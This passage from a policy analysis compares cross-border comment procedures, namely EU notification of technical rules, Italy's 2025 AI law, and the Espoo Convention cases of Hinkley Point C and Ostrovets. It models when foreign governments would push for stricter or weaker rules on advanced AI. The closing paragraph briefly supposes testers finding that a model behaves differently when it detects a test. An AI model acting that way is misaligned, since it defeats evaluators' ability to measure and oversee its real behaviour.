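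Suppose Norland were an EU member and fined a shop for selling heaters without the safety switch. If Norland had never notified the rule, the shop could ask a local court to set the rule aside, even if the switch prevents many fires. This gives governments a strong reason to notify, but a ministry's failure to do so can also leave the public less protected from fires.

The procedure also makes it slower to tighten a draft than to loosen it. A state must notify again, and wait again, if it adds requirements, makes them more restrictive or brings the start date forward. Norland would have to wait another three months if Estmark's fire service persuaded it to cut its limit from 30 seconds to 10, but generally not if Estmark's manufacturers persuaded it to allow 60. Other states can fairly ask to see a stricter version before it binds their companies, but a regulator in a hurry might decide that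 a late improvement isn't worth the wait.

### How often states object

The table below combines the European Commission's *On the operation of the Single Market Transparency Directive* (2022), its *Statistics on technical regulations notified in 2023 under the 2015/1535 notification procedure* (2024) and its latest scoreboard, *Notifications in the field of technical regulations (TRIS) and services (IMI)*. The last column includes a few drafts from non-EU countries that take part in the procedure.

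| | Yearly average, 2016–2020 | 2023 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts notified | 711 | 762 | 787 |
| Detailed opinions from the Commission | 42 | 19 | 40 |
| Detailed opinions from member states | 49 | 17 | 43 |
| Comments from the Commission | 163 | 77 | 59 |
| Comments from member states | 95 | 51 | 70 |

In the latest period, the Commission and member states issued 83 detailed opinions on 787 drafts. Several opinions can concern the same draft, so at least 89 percent of the drafts received none. The Commission itself issued detailed opinions on 5 percent of member states' drafts. In 2014 and 2015 it did so for about 10 percent, according to a European Parliament summary. The Commission now concentrates on the rules with the largest effect on trade, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that national drafts have improved.

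States withdrew 29 of the 787 drafts, or 3.7 percent. The scoreboard doesn't give their reasons, and neither it nor the 2023 statistics include the number of drafts that states amended. Outsiders could in principle count these by comparing drafts with final texts, but states had supplied final texts for only 30 percent of the latest drafts, compared with 71 percent for 2016 to 2020. Some of the latest drafts without final texts are still going through parliaments.

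Anyone can comment on a draft through the procedure's public website, so an Italian patients' group can comment on a French rule without first persuading a trade ministry. In the latest period, companies, associations and others sent 611 contributions on only 94 drafts.

### What the Commission wanted from Italy

Italy's cabinet approved an AI bill in April 2024. The bill set principles for using AI in health care, work, courts and public administration, named the authorities that would supervise AI, and created a crime of unlawfully spreading deepfakes. Italy notified the European Commission of the bill on 2 August, one day after the EU's AI Act entered into force. The Commission responded with a detailed opinion on 4 November, according to *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* (Agrati, 2025), a legal comparison of the bill's successive versions.

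Accounts differ on how much of the bill the opinion covered. *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”* (Burelli, 2025) relies on a parliamentary record and names only two provisions, which Italy had notified as technical rules. One concerned labels on AI-generated content, and the other directed public bodies to favour suppliers that keep critical data in Italian data centres. *AI Legislation*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives a much longer list, including the bill's definitions, its rules for doctors, courts and professionals, and the independence of its supervisors. The Commission probably commented on the whole bill, although only two provisions fell under the directive.

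The Senate amended the bill in March 2025, and the lower house amended it again in June. The Senate then gave it final approval at the third reading, as Fotina reports in *AI, final go-ahead from the Senate*. Both chambers have to pass the same text, so the version Agrati analysed in July is the one that became law. The law took effect on 10 October 2025, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025) describes it as the first comprehensive national AI law in the EU.

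| Subject | Bill notified in 2024 | Law of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI model | Italy's own, broader than the EU's | Refers to the AI Act | Mostly clarified |
| AI-generated content | A visible "AI" mark or a spoken notice at the start and end; video platforms let users declare AI content | Article deleted | Diluted |
| Patients | Told that AI is in use, what its benefits are and how it reaches decisions | Told that AI is in use | Diluted |
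| Courts | AI only for organising work and for legal research | Other uses possible, but judges make every decision | Diluted |
| Professions such as law | AI "permitted" only for supporting tasks | AI "aimed" only at supporting tasks | Unclear |
| Public purchasing | Favour suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italy | May favour suppliers that keep "strategic" data in Italy | Diluted if location matters |
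| Supervisors | Two government agencies | The same two agencies | None |

None of these changes strengthened the bill. Italy accepted most of the Commission's requests to loosen its rules but refused the main request to tighten them. The Commission had objected that the two agencies, one for digital services and one for cybersecurity, belong to the government and so can't be fully independent. An independent supervisor would be better placed to investigate a ministry that uses a faulty AI system to assess benefit claims. ADVANT Nctm's *Italy has its law on artificial intelligence* lists this objection as unresolved in the final law.

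The same law firm is only partly right that the burden on doctors, courts and professionals is also unresolved. Agrati's comparison shows that the Senate softened the rules for all three, but the rules remain, and professionals must still tell their clients when they use AI.

The evidence that the Commission caused the changes is stronger than it is for most changes that follow a WTO comment. According to Hogan Lovells, members of the government stressed that parliament should take the opinion into account. The Senate then deleted the labelling article, one of the two provisions that Burelli names. ADVANT Nctm's *Artificial Intelligence Bill* (March 2025) also attributed the Senate's slow progress partly to the opinion. The standstill itself caused no delay, because it ended around December 2024, well before the Senate's first vote.

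The Commission's objection on data centres was fair, since a server in Milan is not obviously safer than one in Munich, but the remedy was poor. The Commission had criticised the word "critical" as vague, and its replacement, "strategic", is hardly clearer. Agrati points out that the law still favours Italian data centres, if less firmly. Some senators had proposed extending the preference to data centres anywhere in the EU, which would have removed the discrimination and kept the duty firm. In the same round of amendments, the Senate added a stricter rule requiring AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy. *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Camera dei deputati, 2025), a paper by the lower house's researchers, notes that the AI Act contains no such requirement.

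### Duplication or protection

The procedure pulls national rules towards the common EU level because states and the Commission issue detailed opinions about obstacles to trade or conflicts with EU law. They can easily object to a rule that is stricter for companies than other states' rules, but they can object to one that protects people too little only if it falls below what EU law already requires, as with the independence of Italy's supervisors.

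States have less freedom to write their own rules where the EU has passed a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The Court of Justice held in 1973 that states generally may not restate a regulation as national law, because people might then not know which version binds them. If a regulation is also meant to set the maximum, states may not add to it. Burelli notes that this limit is less certain for the AI Act, because the Act leaves states some room. Italy dropped its labels without testing in court whether they were allowed. A detailed opinion can therefore lead a government to drop a lawful rule to avoid the risk of a lawsuit.

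Whether the loss matters depends on what the EU rule covers. Italy's definition of an AI model mostly duplicated EU law. Working with two definitions would have raised companies' legal costs with no obvious gain in safety. The final law also clarifies that courts should interpret it in line with the AI Act, whereas the bill had mentioned only EU law in general.

The labels partly duplicated the AI Act, which requires developers to make AI-generated content detectable as artificial and those who use it to disclose it in some cases. But the Act doesn't specify a mark. If an Italian channel showed a documentary with an AI-generated reconstruction of a Roman street, the bill would have required the mark at the beginning and the end, while a line in the credits might be enough under the Act. The EU duties were also not due to start until August 2026, ten months after Italy's law took effect, so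 for a while the deleted article had no replacement. The case for deleting it is that a film sold in 27 countries might have needed 27 different marks, and viewers may learn to recognise a common one more easily.

Patients probably lost more, since the bill would have given them a right to learn how an AI system reached a medical recommendation. Burelli argues that EU data protection law already gives people enough information when an automated system makes a sensitive health decision, but Italy's law leaves every medical decision to a doctor. If an AI system recommends against surgery and the doctor agrees, the decision may not count as automated, and the patient might then have no right to an explanation of the system's recommendation.

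The text that reached the lower house also stated that the law creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act, either for AI systems or for general-purpose models. If Italy later wanted to require developers to report the theft of a model's weights within one day, instead of the five days in the EU's code of practice, it would have to abandon that principle, and the Commission would probably object. If five days is too long, Italy's best option is to persuade the rest of the EU to shorten the deadline, which would take longer but protect more people.

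In the EU, the common rule still applies when a country drops its own. When Thailand dropped its pictorial warnings on alcohol after objections at the WTO, no common warning replaced them. The EU procedure comes closest to leaving such a gap when the Commission freezes a national draft because an EU law is on its way. People may then have neither law until the EU adopts its own or the Commission gives up, which ends the freeze. The Commission froze drafts this way only twice in 2023.

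### What the WTO committee would need

| Power | EU procedure | WTO committee | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop adoption while others comment | Three months | No fixed standstill | An agreement |
| Extend the wait after a serious objection | To four or six months | No | An agreement |
| Make the state respond | After a detailed opinion | Must discuss comments on request | An agreement |
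| Make the state notify a stricter version again | Yes | Recommended after substantial changes | An agreement |
| Freeze a draft until there is a common rule | 12 to 18 months | No | A shared legislature |
| Disapply an unnotified rule | Yes, in national courts | No | A shared court that national courts obey |
| Sue a state that ignores an objection | The Commission can | Another government can, but the loser can often block the result | A working court |

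Governments could agree on the first four powers by treaty without giving up any control over the content of their rules. The freeze makes sense only if somebody can write the common rule that governments are waiting for. WTO members have no shared legislature, so a freeze there would give the objecting government only a delay.

The penalty for failing to notify is the hardest part of the procedure to copy. National courts in the EU apply the rulings of the Court of Justice even against their own governments, and most countries have no foreign court with that authority. A parliament could instead pass a law barring its courts from enforcing any AI rule the government had not notified, but it could also repeal that law whenever it became inconvenient.

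Without such a court, a standstill would depend mostly on governments keeping their word. Even in the EU, almost every member state failed to notify or renotify some drafts in 2017, 2018 and 2019, though usually no more than ten a year, according to the Commission's report for 2016 to 2020.

The EU is also stricter about emergencies. A state can skip the standstill for urgent reasons of health or safety, but only if the circumstances are serious and "unforeseeable". The Commission judges whether they are. Under the TBT Agreement, a government can act on a problem that only threatens to arise. If a new AI model helped people make a biological weapon, a state could probably show urgency, but it might struggle to show that the danger was unforeseeable, since researchers have warned about it for years.

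## Nuclear plants near borders: comments from those who bear the risk

Under the Espoo Convention, governments comment on another country's project because it may harm their people, whereas at the WTO and in the EU's standstill procedure they mostly comment on drafts that may cost their companies money. The 1991 convention applies to large projects such as dams, motorways and nuclear plants. Before deciding whether to go ahead with one, a state must notify the countries the project could harm, consult them and their public, and take the results into account.

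The convention has 45 parties, according to UN Today's *When decisions cross borders*, and most are European. Countries in other parts of the world can't join until an amendment takes effect, and the EU has urged Britain and Armenia to ratify it, according to a paper from the Council of the European Union.

### From notification to monitoring

Suppose Norland plans a nuclear plant 30 kilometres from its border with Estmark. Under the treaty text in UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), the two countries would go through these steps:

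1. Norland notifies Estmark as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public.
2. Estmark replies that it wants to take part. If it declines or misses the deadline, Norland doesn't have to take the remaining steps.
3. Norland sends Estmark its assessment of the plant's effects. People in the parts of Estmark at risk can comment, and their opportunity must be equivalent to that of people in Norland.
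4. The two governments discuss how to reduce the harm. They can also discuss alternatives, including not building the plant.
5. Norland takes "due account" of the assessment, the comments and the discussions, then sends Estmark its decision and the reasons for it.
6. If important new information emerges before work starts, Estmark can ask for talks on whether to revise the decision. The two countries may also agree to monitor the plant, and must consult again if the monitoring reveals significant harm.

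Norland can still build the plant over Estmark's objections. But it has to give Estmark its reasons without being asked, while a WTO member has to justify a rule only on request.

The procedure has a weak point at the start, because Norland itself judges whether its plant is likely to cause significant harm in Estmark. If Norland decides it isn't, it doesn't notify Estmark. Estmark can then ask for information. If the two still disagree, either can put the question to a commission of inquiry, which can only advise. Norland may also withhold information to protect industrial secrets or national security.

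The convention covers individual projects, not general rules. If Norland relaxed its national rule on how thick a reactor's outer shell must be, Estmark would have no right under the convention to comment on the change. It could comment only when Norland planned a particular plant with a thinner shell. For policies, plans and programmes, governments promise only to "endeavour" to apply the same principles.

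A protocol adopted in 2003 extends the convention's principles to plans, programmes, policies and legislation, according to UNECE, the UN commission that runs both treaties, but the duties are much stronger for plans and programmes. If Norland writes a national energy plan that could significantly harm Estmark's environment, it must assess the effects and consult Estmark. If it drafts a law, it only has to try to consider environmental and health concerns, and has no duty to consult anyone abroad. The rule on reactor shells would probably fall under this weaker duty, so Estmark would have a firm right to comment on the plant and the energy plan, but not on the safety rule.

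### Hinkley Point C

Britain's newest nuclear plant, Hinkley Point C, is under construction on the Bristol Channel, about 240 kilometres from the Irish coast. The British government concluded that the plant was unlikely to have significant effects in other countries and did not formally notify them under the convention.

Other governments still had some chance to take part. According to Local Government Lawyer's *An Taisce loses challenge to Hinkley Point C consent*, Britain invited Ireland to join the planning process a month before the developer applied for permission, but Ireland declined. Austria asked to join in September 2012 and sent its comments on 5 March 2013, two weeks before the British government approved the plant. British officials took those comments into account. A German member of parliament complained that month that Germany had not been involved. An Taisce, an Irish conservation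 charity, challenged the approval in the English courts and lost.

The disagreement was mostly about what makes harm "likely". Suppose a plant runs for 60 years and has a one in a million chance each year of an accident that spreads radiation abroad. The chance of such an accident over the plant's lifetime is about 1 in 17,000. Few people would call that likely, but the accident could force whole towns to evacuate. Almost no nuclear plant would require notification if governments looked only at the probability, but almost every plant near a border would if they also considered the size of the harm.

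The convention's Implementation Committee, which examines whether parties follow the treaty, took the second view. It first told Britain of a "profound suspicion of non-compliance", according to Energy Voice's *UN warning Hinkley Point nuclear plant plans*. By May 2016 it had found that Britain had failed in its duty to examine how a nuclear accident might affect other countries, according to a question to ministers in Parallel Parliament's *Hinkley Point C Power Station* (2016). The minister, Andrea Leadsom, replied that the convention's parties still had to adopt the committee's recommendations. Britain gave the plant its final approval that September. The committee then asked Britain to suspend work until Britain had assessed the environmental impact, according to The Independent, but construction continued.

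The parties met in Minsk in June 2017 and did not endorse the recommendations. A month later, the UK government (2017) wrote to Germany, denying any breach but offering it a chance to comment. The letter linked to a non-technical summary of the environmental assessment. Germany thus got documents four years after the 2013 decision they were supposed to inform, though it could have had them before that decision.

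A second treaty body, the compliance committee of the Aarhus Convention, found that Britain had failed the German public. The convention gives the public rights to environmental information and to take part in environmental decisions. The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention* reports the committee's view that authorities must consider how bad an accident would be even if the risk is very small. The government replied that it had consulted extensively before approval and was confident that the plant would have no significant adverse effect abroad.

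There is no public sign that foreign comments changed the plant. Its developer has said that British regulations required 7,000 design changes. The nuclear regulator, ONR, reviewed this claim and found that many of the changes came from experience with other plants of the same design. Austria's comments arrived two weeks before the approval, so officials had little time to act on them.

The dispute seems to have changed how Britain treated its next plant, Sizewell C. In 2020, the Planning Inspectorate again concluded that the project was not likely to have significant effects abroad. But this time the government informed all states that had signed the Espoo and Aarhus conventions and invited them to take part, according to NucNet's *UK begins cross-border consultations on Sizewell C EPR project* (2020). Britain could do this without admitting that it had been wrong about Hinkley.

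Austria accepted the invitation, and its comments were technical. *NPP Sizewell C Final Expert Statement* (2022), from Austria's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, examined a system meant to catch and cool the reactor core if it melts through its vessel. It pointed out that the British regulator had closed only 11 of its 26 findings on matters that needed more work in the British version of the design. It also argued that nobody could prove "beyond doubt" that a severe accident with a large release of radiation was impossible. No reactor could meet that standard, so the argument amounts to opposing nuclear power. The comment about open findings is more useful, because British officials could check each finding and ask the developer when it would be closed.

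### Ostrovets

Belarus notified its neighbours about its nuclear plant at Ostrovets only after it had begun preparing the site. The plant has two Russian-designed reactors and is about 40 kilometres from Vilnius, Lithuania's capital, which has more than half a million people. *The EIA Process of the Belarus Nuclear Power Plant*, a 2014 fact-sheet that gives Lithuania's account of the early years, dates the start of preparatory work to 2008 and the notification to 24 August 2009.

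Belarus compared many sites for its nuclear plant, starting with a list of 74, and chose Ostrovets. Lithuania asked why it had picked that site, whether the ground was suitable, and what an accident would do to people in Lithuania. It also asked about emergency plans, nuclear waste, and the effect on the river Neris and on drinking water. After reading the assessment, Lithuania told Belarus that it did not approve of building the plant there, according to the environmental group Bellona (2010).

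Lithuania complained to the Implementation Committee in June 2011. In April 2013, the committee found that Belarus had an adequate legal procedure and that its notification contained the required information on the project and the deadline. But it found that Belarus had broken the rules on public participation, assessment documents, consultation and the final decision. It asked Belarus to answer all of Lithuania's questions in detail and take its experts' comments into account, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee finds that Belarus breached the international convention*. The convention's parties endorsed the findings in 2014.

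The table combines the fact-sheet with a later Lithuanian note in the Council of the European Union's *Intermediary Sessions of the Meetings of the Parties to the Convention* (2018).

| What Lithuania wanted | What Belarus did |
|---|---|
| An updated assessment that answered its questions | Sent about 1,000 pages in June 2013, which Lithuanian experts recognised as the 2010 version |
| A new public hearing in Lithuania | Held an event in Ostrovets in August 2013, for which Lithuanians needed visas |
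| A full review of the site by the International Atomic Energy Agency | Invited the agency in 2017, but excluded population density, earthquakes and geology from the review |
| A stress test of the plant like those in the EU | Committed itself to one in 2011 and presented its report in 2017 |
| All recommended safety improvements before the plant started | Started the first reactor in November 2020, with many of Lithuania's questions still open |

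The translation of the assessment was so poor that the Lithuanian public could hardly have commented on it. It used the Lithuanian word for vegetation to translate "plant" in "nuclear power plant", and in places it named Uzbekistan instead of Lithuania. Belarus wanted to discuss the document with the Lithuanian public two weeks after sending it.

This account is mostly Lithuania's. Malkina (2016), in *Speech of the head of Belarusian delegation*, told the committee that the two countries were holding their first expert dialogue, which Belarus had been seeking for five years. Each government blamed the other for the lack of talks. The committee could read the documents itself, so its findings don't depend on which government was right.

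The stress test probably did more for the plant's safety than the assessment did. EU regulators reviewed Belarus's report in 2018 and recommended improvements to the design. Lithuania said they had found "serious deficiencies". But the review was part of a separate EU process, not the convention, and Lithuania's note doesn't make clear how many of the improvements Belarus made. The convention contributed more to monitoring. Belarus drew up a programme to monitor the plant's effects, responding to requests from Austria, Latvia, Poland and Ukraine and to the committee's recommendations.

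### What happened when the host refused

The parties' meeting of June 2017 ended without new decisions on either plant. The Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2019) reports that they adopted a decision on each plant in February 2019, by a three-quarters vote instead of the usual consensus. The decision on Belarus came when the plant was close to completion, and was based on the committee's finding that the documents did not justify the choice of Ostrovets.

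In December 2020, a month after the first reactor began producing electricity, the parties repeated that Belarus had broken the convention. They did so again in 2023, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Environment's *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (2023). The Espoo Convention Implementation Committee says Belarus and Lithuania send annual reports on the case and comment on each other's.

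The legal force of these decisions is uncertain. In 2019 the parties recalled that the decisions were binding on all of them. Craik and Koivurova, in *Subsidiary Decision-making under the Espoo Convention*, describe a "twilight legal status" in which decisions are formally non-binding but carry authority. The difference mattered little at Ostrovets, because nobody could make Belarus stop building.

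In March 2026, Lithuania was still waiting for answers to many technical questions, including some that its nuclear regulator had sent in May 2025. Belarusian officials had meanwhile announced that they might build a third reactor, according to Lithuania's note in the Council of the European Union's *Environmental and safety implications of the Belarusian Nuclear Power Plant in Ostrovets* (2026).

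Belarus has followed the procedure more closely for a planned radioactive waste facility. At the end of 2025, it sent Lithuania a notification listing three possible sites, and Lithuania replied with 27 comments. By July 2026, Belarus had also sent its environmental assessment, and Lithuania was inviting its public to comment, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Environment's *Public invited to comment on planned radioactive waste facility in Belarus* (2026). But Lithuania's March note cites media reports that Belarus may already have chosen the site nearest Vilnius and started work there. If so, Lithuania is again being consulted on a decision that Belarus has already made.

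### The missing statistics

Nobody seems to have compared a large number of Espoo projects with and without foreign comments, as Lam did for WTO drafts. The available studies answer narrower questions:

- Nordregio, a Nordic research institute, published a study of five large Nordic projects. Environmental assessment had limited influence on planning and decisions in three of them and a clear influence in one, while its role in the fifth was unclear. The study is about assessment in general and doesn't isolate the effect of comments from abroad. Four of the five projects were also under great political pressure, so they may not be typical.
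- Jalava, Pölönen and Hokkanen (2011), in *The effectiveness of the Finnish EIA system*, concluded that assessment had clearly improved the chances of good environmental decisions in Finland. This is encouraging, but the study is about a domestic system in a country where officials generally follow the rules.
- *Hazardous installations outside the EU* (2026) is a study of the dispute between Lithuania and Belarus, and finds that it exposed limits in how assessment works in practice. It can't show how often those limits matter elsewhere.

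Hinkley and Ostrovets are also a poor guide to the average project, because both reached the committee through complaints. If Norland moved a chemical plant ten kilometres further from the border after a letter from Estmark, nobody would complain and probably nobody would write about it. The convention may therefore work better than it appears from its famous cases. Researchers could test this by comparing neighbours' comments with the reasons the host must give them for its final decision.

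### Exporters and neighbours

Exporters and neighbours tend to ask for opposite things. Suppose Estmark's companies make reactor shells and want to sell them in Norland. If Norland proposes a rule requiring thicker shells, Estmark's trade ministry will probably comment that the rule is too expensive. If Norland also plans to build a reactor 30 kilometres from Estmark, Estmark's environment ministry will probably want the shell to be even thicker. Estmark's view then depends partly on which ministry writes the comment.

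Delegates at the WTO asked Ireland, Thailand and Chile about costs, trade restrictions and weaker alternatives. Lithuania and Austria, commenting on foreign nuclear plants, asked about accidents, cooling systems and emergency plans. Almost all their requests would have strengthened protection or at least revealed more about the risk. People exposed to a foreign company's AI model would have a similar reason to ask for stronger safeguards.

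Neighbours are biased towards stricter rules, though, when someone else pays for them. A safety system that costs Norland 500 million euros and prevents 50 million euros of expected damage isn't worth building, but Estmark has good reason to ask for it if Norland pays. Exporters have the opposite bias, because they pay some of the cost of a rule and get little of the protection, so they may oppose a rule that is well worth its cost. A regulator who hears from only one of these groups will get a biased view of the rule.

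Neighbours may also have motives unrelated to safety. Belarus's environment ministry criticized Lithuania's "non-constructive politicized position" on the plant's location, according to BelTA's *The decision of Geneva Meeting undermined the credibility of the Espoo Convention* (2019). Lithuania had closed its nuclear plant at Ignalina in 2009 and planned to replace it, so Ostrovets was a potential competitor. The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity* (2019) reports that Lithuania also refused to let electricity from Ostrovets into its market, and welcomed the 2019 decision as legal support for that policy.

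Competition is unlikely to be the main reason for Lithuania's objections. Lithuania shelved its replacement plant after voters rejected it in a 2012 referendum, yet it was still objecting to Ostrovets in 2026. A government that only wanted to keep out cheap electricity would also have had less reason to ask about geology and emergency plans, or to want the site inspected by outside experts, who might have approved it. Distrust of Belarus and Russia probably played a part, but it also makes the safety concern more reasonable, because Lithuania can't count on prompt and honest information after an accident.

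Domestic politics better explains the opposition from Austria, whose voters rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum. Hinkley is roughly 1,000 kilometres from Austria's western border, but Austria did more to oppose it than Ireland's government did. Austria challenged the plant's British subsidy in the EU's courts and lost. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Hinkley Point C* (2020) explains that one of Austria's main arguments concerned whether the subsidy corrected a market failure, not radiation. The Irish government, which had much more to fear from an accident, declined to take part. Exposure to a risk gives a government a reason to comment but doesn't guarantee that it will.

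The convention has some protection against bad motives. A committee examines the complaints, and it rejected parts of Lithuania's. The member nominated by Azerbaijan was absent when the committee prepared a decision on that country. EU states voted for the 2019 decision on Britain while Britain was still an EU member, which suggests that they don't use the treaty only against opponents. In November 2025, the committee found that France had broken the convention by extending the life of a reactor at Tricastin without a cross-border assessment, according to Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025). That finding was due to go to the parties for confirmation in December 2026.

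A regulator can also judge a comment without knowing why somebody sent it. Austria may have counted the unresolved findings on Sizewell's reactor design because its voters dislike nuclear power, but the British regulator could still check Austria's count of 15.

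## What a comment process for advanced AI rules would do

The cases so far differ in who could comment, what the commenters stood to lose and what powers they had:

| Case | Who could comment | What they stood to lose | Public? | Duty to reply | Power to delay | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand's alcohol and snack labels | WTO members | Exports | Committee minutes | On request | None fixed | Diluted |
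| Chile's food labels | WTO members | Exports | Committee minutes | On request | None fixed | Smaller and later, same basic design |
| Ireland's alcohol labels | WTO members, EU states | Exports | Partly | On request; stronger in the EU | Up to six months in the EU | Wording kept, start later delayed |
| Australia's plain tobacco packs | WTO members | Exports | Minutes and rulings | On request | None fixed | None |
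| EU AI Act | WTO members | Software sales, trade secrets | Committee minutes | On request | None fixed | Mixed, mostly for other reasons |
| China's AI labelling standard | WTO members | Sales of AI services | No known comments | On request | None fixed | None traced |
| EU code of practice for AI | Nobody abroad by right | US companies' costs | US letter unpublished | None | None | Little after the letter |
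| EU cybersecurity revision | Anyone, through EU feedback | Chinese equipment sales | China published a summary | None | None, but China threatened countermeasures | Probably diluted, not yet law |
| Italy's AI law | European Commission, EU states, the public | A uniform EU market | Partly | After a detailed opinion | Three months or more | Mostly diluted |
| Hinkley Point C | Exposed states and their public | Safety | Mostly | Reasons for the decision, once the host notifies | None fixed | None visible |
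| Ostrovets | Exposed states and their public | Safety | Mostly | Reasons for the decision | None fixed | More monitoring, same site |

Governments whose companies would pay mostly asked for lighter rules, and governments whose people might suffer from an accident mostly asked for more protection or more information. But what they stood to lose was a poor guide to what they got. Thailand gave way on both of its labels, Ireland and Australia kept theirs despite similar complaints, and Lithuania could not stop a reactor 40 kilometres from its capital.

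No rule in the table clearly became stricter because of foreign comments. Belarus's monitoring programme comes closest. Brazil's remark about fast food might have led to a stricter rule in Chile, but the health ministry had not acted on it by 2019. Most of the cases come from a trade committee, where few governments have a reason to ask for stricter rules, so the lack of examples doesn't prove that comments can't strengthen a rule.

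Formal powers only partly explain whether a government changes its draft. A standstill coincided with large changes in Italy, but Ireland waited for its standstill to end. Although China had no right to a delay or a reply over the cybersecurity law, it may still have got much of its first request because it could use its large market as a threat.

A few governments' responses also didn't fit the pattern. The European Commission wanted Italy's AI supervisors to be more independent. Ireland's government declined to comment on Hinkley, while Austria, about 1,000 kilometres away, objected for years. Researchers mostly chose these cases because something interesting happened in them, so the table can suggest causes, but we can't use it to estimate how likely an outcome is.

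### A model of who asks for what

A government that thinks only of its own country will ask for a stricter rule when the harm its people avoid is worth more than the compliance costs they bear. Let H be the yearly harm that the rule would avoid worldwide and C the yearly cost of complying with it. If a state would otherwise suffer a share h of that harm, and would pay a share c of the cost, it asks for the rule when

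h × H > c × C

If H and C are equal, the state only has to compare its two shares. The world as a whole gains whenever H is larger than C.

Suppose a rule requires developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, and complying costs 10 billion euros a year. The numbers in this example are invented, and other countries account for the remaining shares.

| State | Share of cost | Share of harm avoided | Wants the rule if it avoids more than |
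|---|---|---|---|
| Home to major AI developers | 70% | 20% | €35 billion |
| Only uses their models | 1% | 5% | €2 billion |
| Small AI industry | 6% | 4% | €15 billion |

If the rule avoids 20 billion euros of harm, the world gains a net 10 billion a year. The developers' home state still opposes it, because that state would avoid 4 billion of harm but pay 7 billion. The state that only uses AI wants the rule, because it would avoid 1 billion of harm and pay 100 million in higher prices. The state with the small industry also wants it, because it would avoid 800 million of harm and pay 600 million, but it would oppose the rule if its experts put the total harm avoided at 14 billion.

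The state that only uses AI isn't a reliable judge either. It would gain 50 million euros from a rule that avoided 3 billion of harm at a cost of 10 billion, even though the world would lose 7 billion.

Lobbying makes this worse, because a few companies notice their costs more than millions of people notice a small reduction in risk. If governments counted each euro of cost to their own companies three times, the threshold would rise from 35 to 105 billion in the developers' home state and from 15 to 45 billion in the state with the small industry. The second state would then oppose a rule that benefits it. Something like this probably happens when a trade ministry writes the comment without asking the officials responsible for safety.

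The model leaves out tariffs, alliances and public opinion, so it can't explain Austria. It also treats H as known, but governments disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is. A government that doubts the danger will oppose the rule whatever its shares are.

### Importing states and developers' home states

The same model gives opposite predictions depending on which state is writing the rule. Suppose Norland has no large AI developers and drafts a testing rule for every model offered to its people. Estmark, where the developers are based, drafts a testing rule for its own companies. With invented numbers again:

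| | Norland regulates foreign developers | Estmark regulates its own |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | €1 billion | €10 billion |
| Yearly harm avoided | €2 billion | €20 billion |
| Drafting state's share of harm avoided | 90% | 20% |
| Drafting state's share of cost | 15% | 70% |
| Harm avoided in other countries | €200 million | €16 billion |
| Cost to other countries | €850 million | €3 billion |
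| Likely foreign comments | Weaken it | Strengthen it |

Norland's rule mainly protects people in Norland, but foreigners bear most of its costs. They will ask for a less strict rule, as the United States did when it commented on the EU's AI Act. Some of those requests could be justified, because Norland has little reason to consider costs that fall abroad.

This situation may become more common. An expert meeting summary in the Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* treats direct regulation of foreign AI companies as a probable part of making AI development safe. Other countries could fare better than the table assumes if developers apply Norland's tests to the models they sell everywhere. Other importing states would then have a reason to support Norland, but each might rely on the others to submit comments.

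Estmark bears most of the costs of its rules, while most of the benefit goes abroad. Its draft will probably be too weak for the world as a whole, because its government counts only a fifth of the harm. Foreign comments would mostly improve the draft by making it stronger.

Economists have drawn a similar distinction, between rules on products and rules on production. Maggi and Ossa (2020), in *Are Trade Agreements Good For You?*, modelled governments that negotiate regulations under pressure from producers. When a country loosens a standard for products sold there, domestic and foreign producers both gain, so they lobby on the same side. When it loosens a rule on how its own factories operate, its producers gain and their foreign rivals lose, so they lobby on opposite sides. A later version, *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation*, finds that if lobbies are strong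 enough, agreements on product standards deregulate too far, while agreements on production tighten the rules and make people better off.

A duty to protect a model's weights from theft, or to test a model before the company's own staff use it, resembles a factory rule. If the United States drafted such a rule, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to want it strict, and their government might ask for the same thing as countries worried only about the risk. The TBT Agreement covers product rules and mostly leaves out rules like these. The existing WTO process therefore lets governments comment on rules that companies share an interest in opposing, but mostly excludes the rules that foreign comments would be more likely to make stricter.

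This result calls for some caution, partly because Maggi and Ossa studied binding agreements, which are much stronger than comments. Their analysis of product standards left out harm that crosses borders, and they acknowledged that including it would strengthen the case for cooperation. They also set aside rules that restrict the sale of a product because of how its maker produced it, which is roughly what the EU does when it requires foreign developers to manage risks as a condition of selling there. In their model, foreign ownership tends to make agreements less beneficial when lobbies are strong, and a country without AI companies may have pension funds that own shares in them. *Harmonization...What Else?* (Maggi and Mrázová, 2024) uses another model and finds only limited support for the popular criticism that corporate lobbying makes such agreements harmful.

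### The case that comments would strengthen AI rules

Most countries will use advanced AI without any say over how its developers work. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments in July 2026 that an experiment was under way on their societies "without a plan, and without consent", according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. A right to comment on a developer state's draft would give these countries a formal way to ask for more protection. Lithuania had such a right over Ostrovets and got little from it, so the right alone has limited value. But Belarus had already begun preparing the site when it notified Lithuania, whereas a paragraph in a draft law is easy to change.

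Governments would also share what they know. Evidence about AI models should apply across countries more often than evidence about food labels. Thai and Chilean shoppers may read the same symbol differently, but a model that can help an evaluator in London plan a cyberattack can probably help one in Jakarta too. If Singapore's testers found that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, that finding would be useful to every regulator drafting a testing rule.

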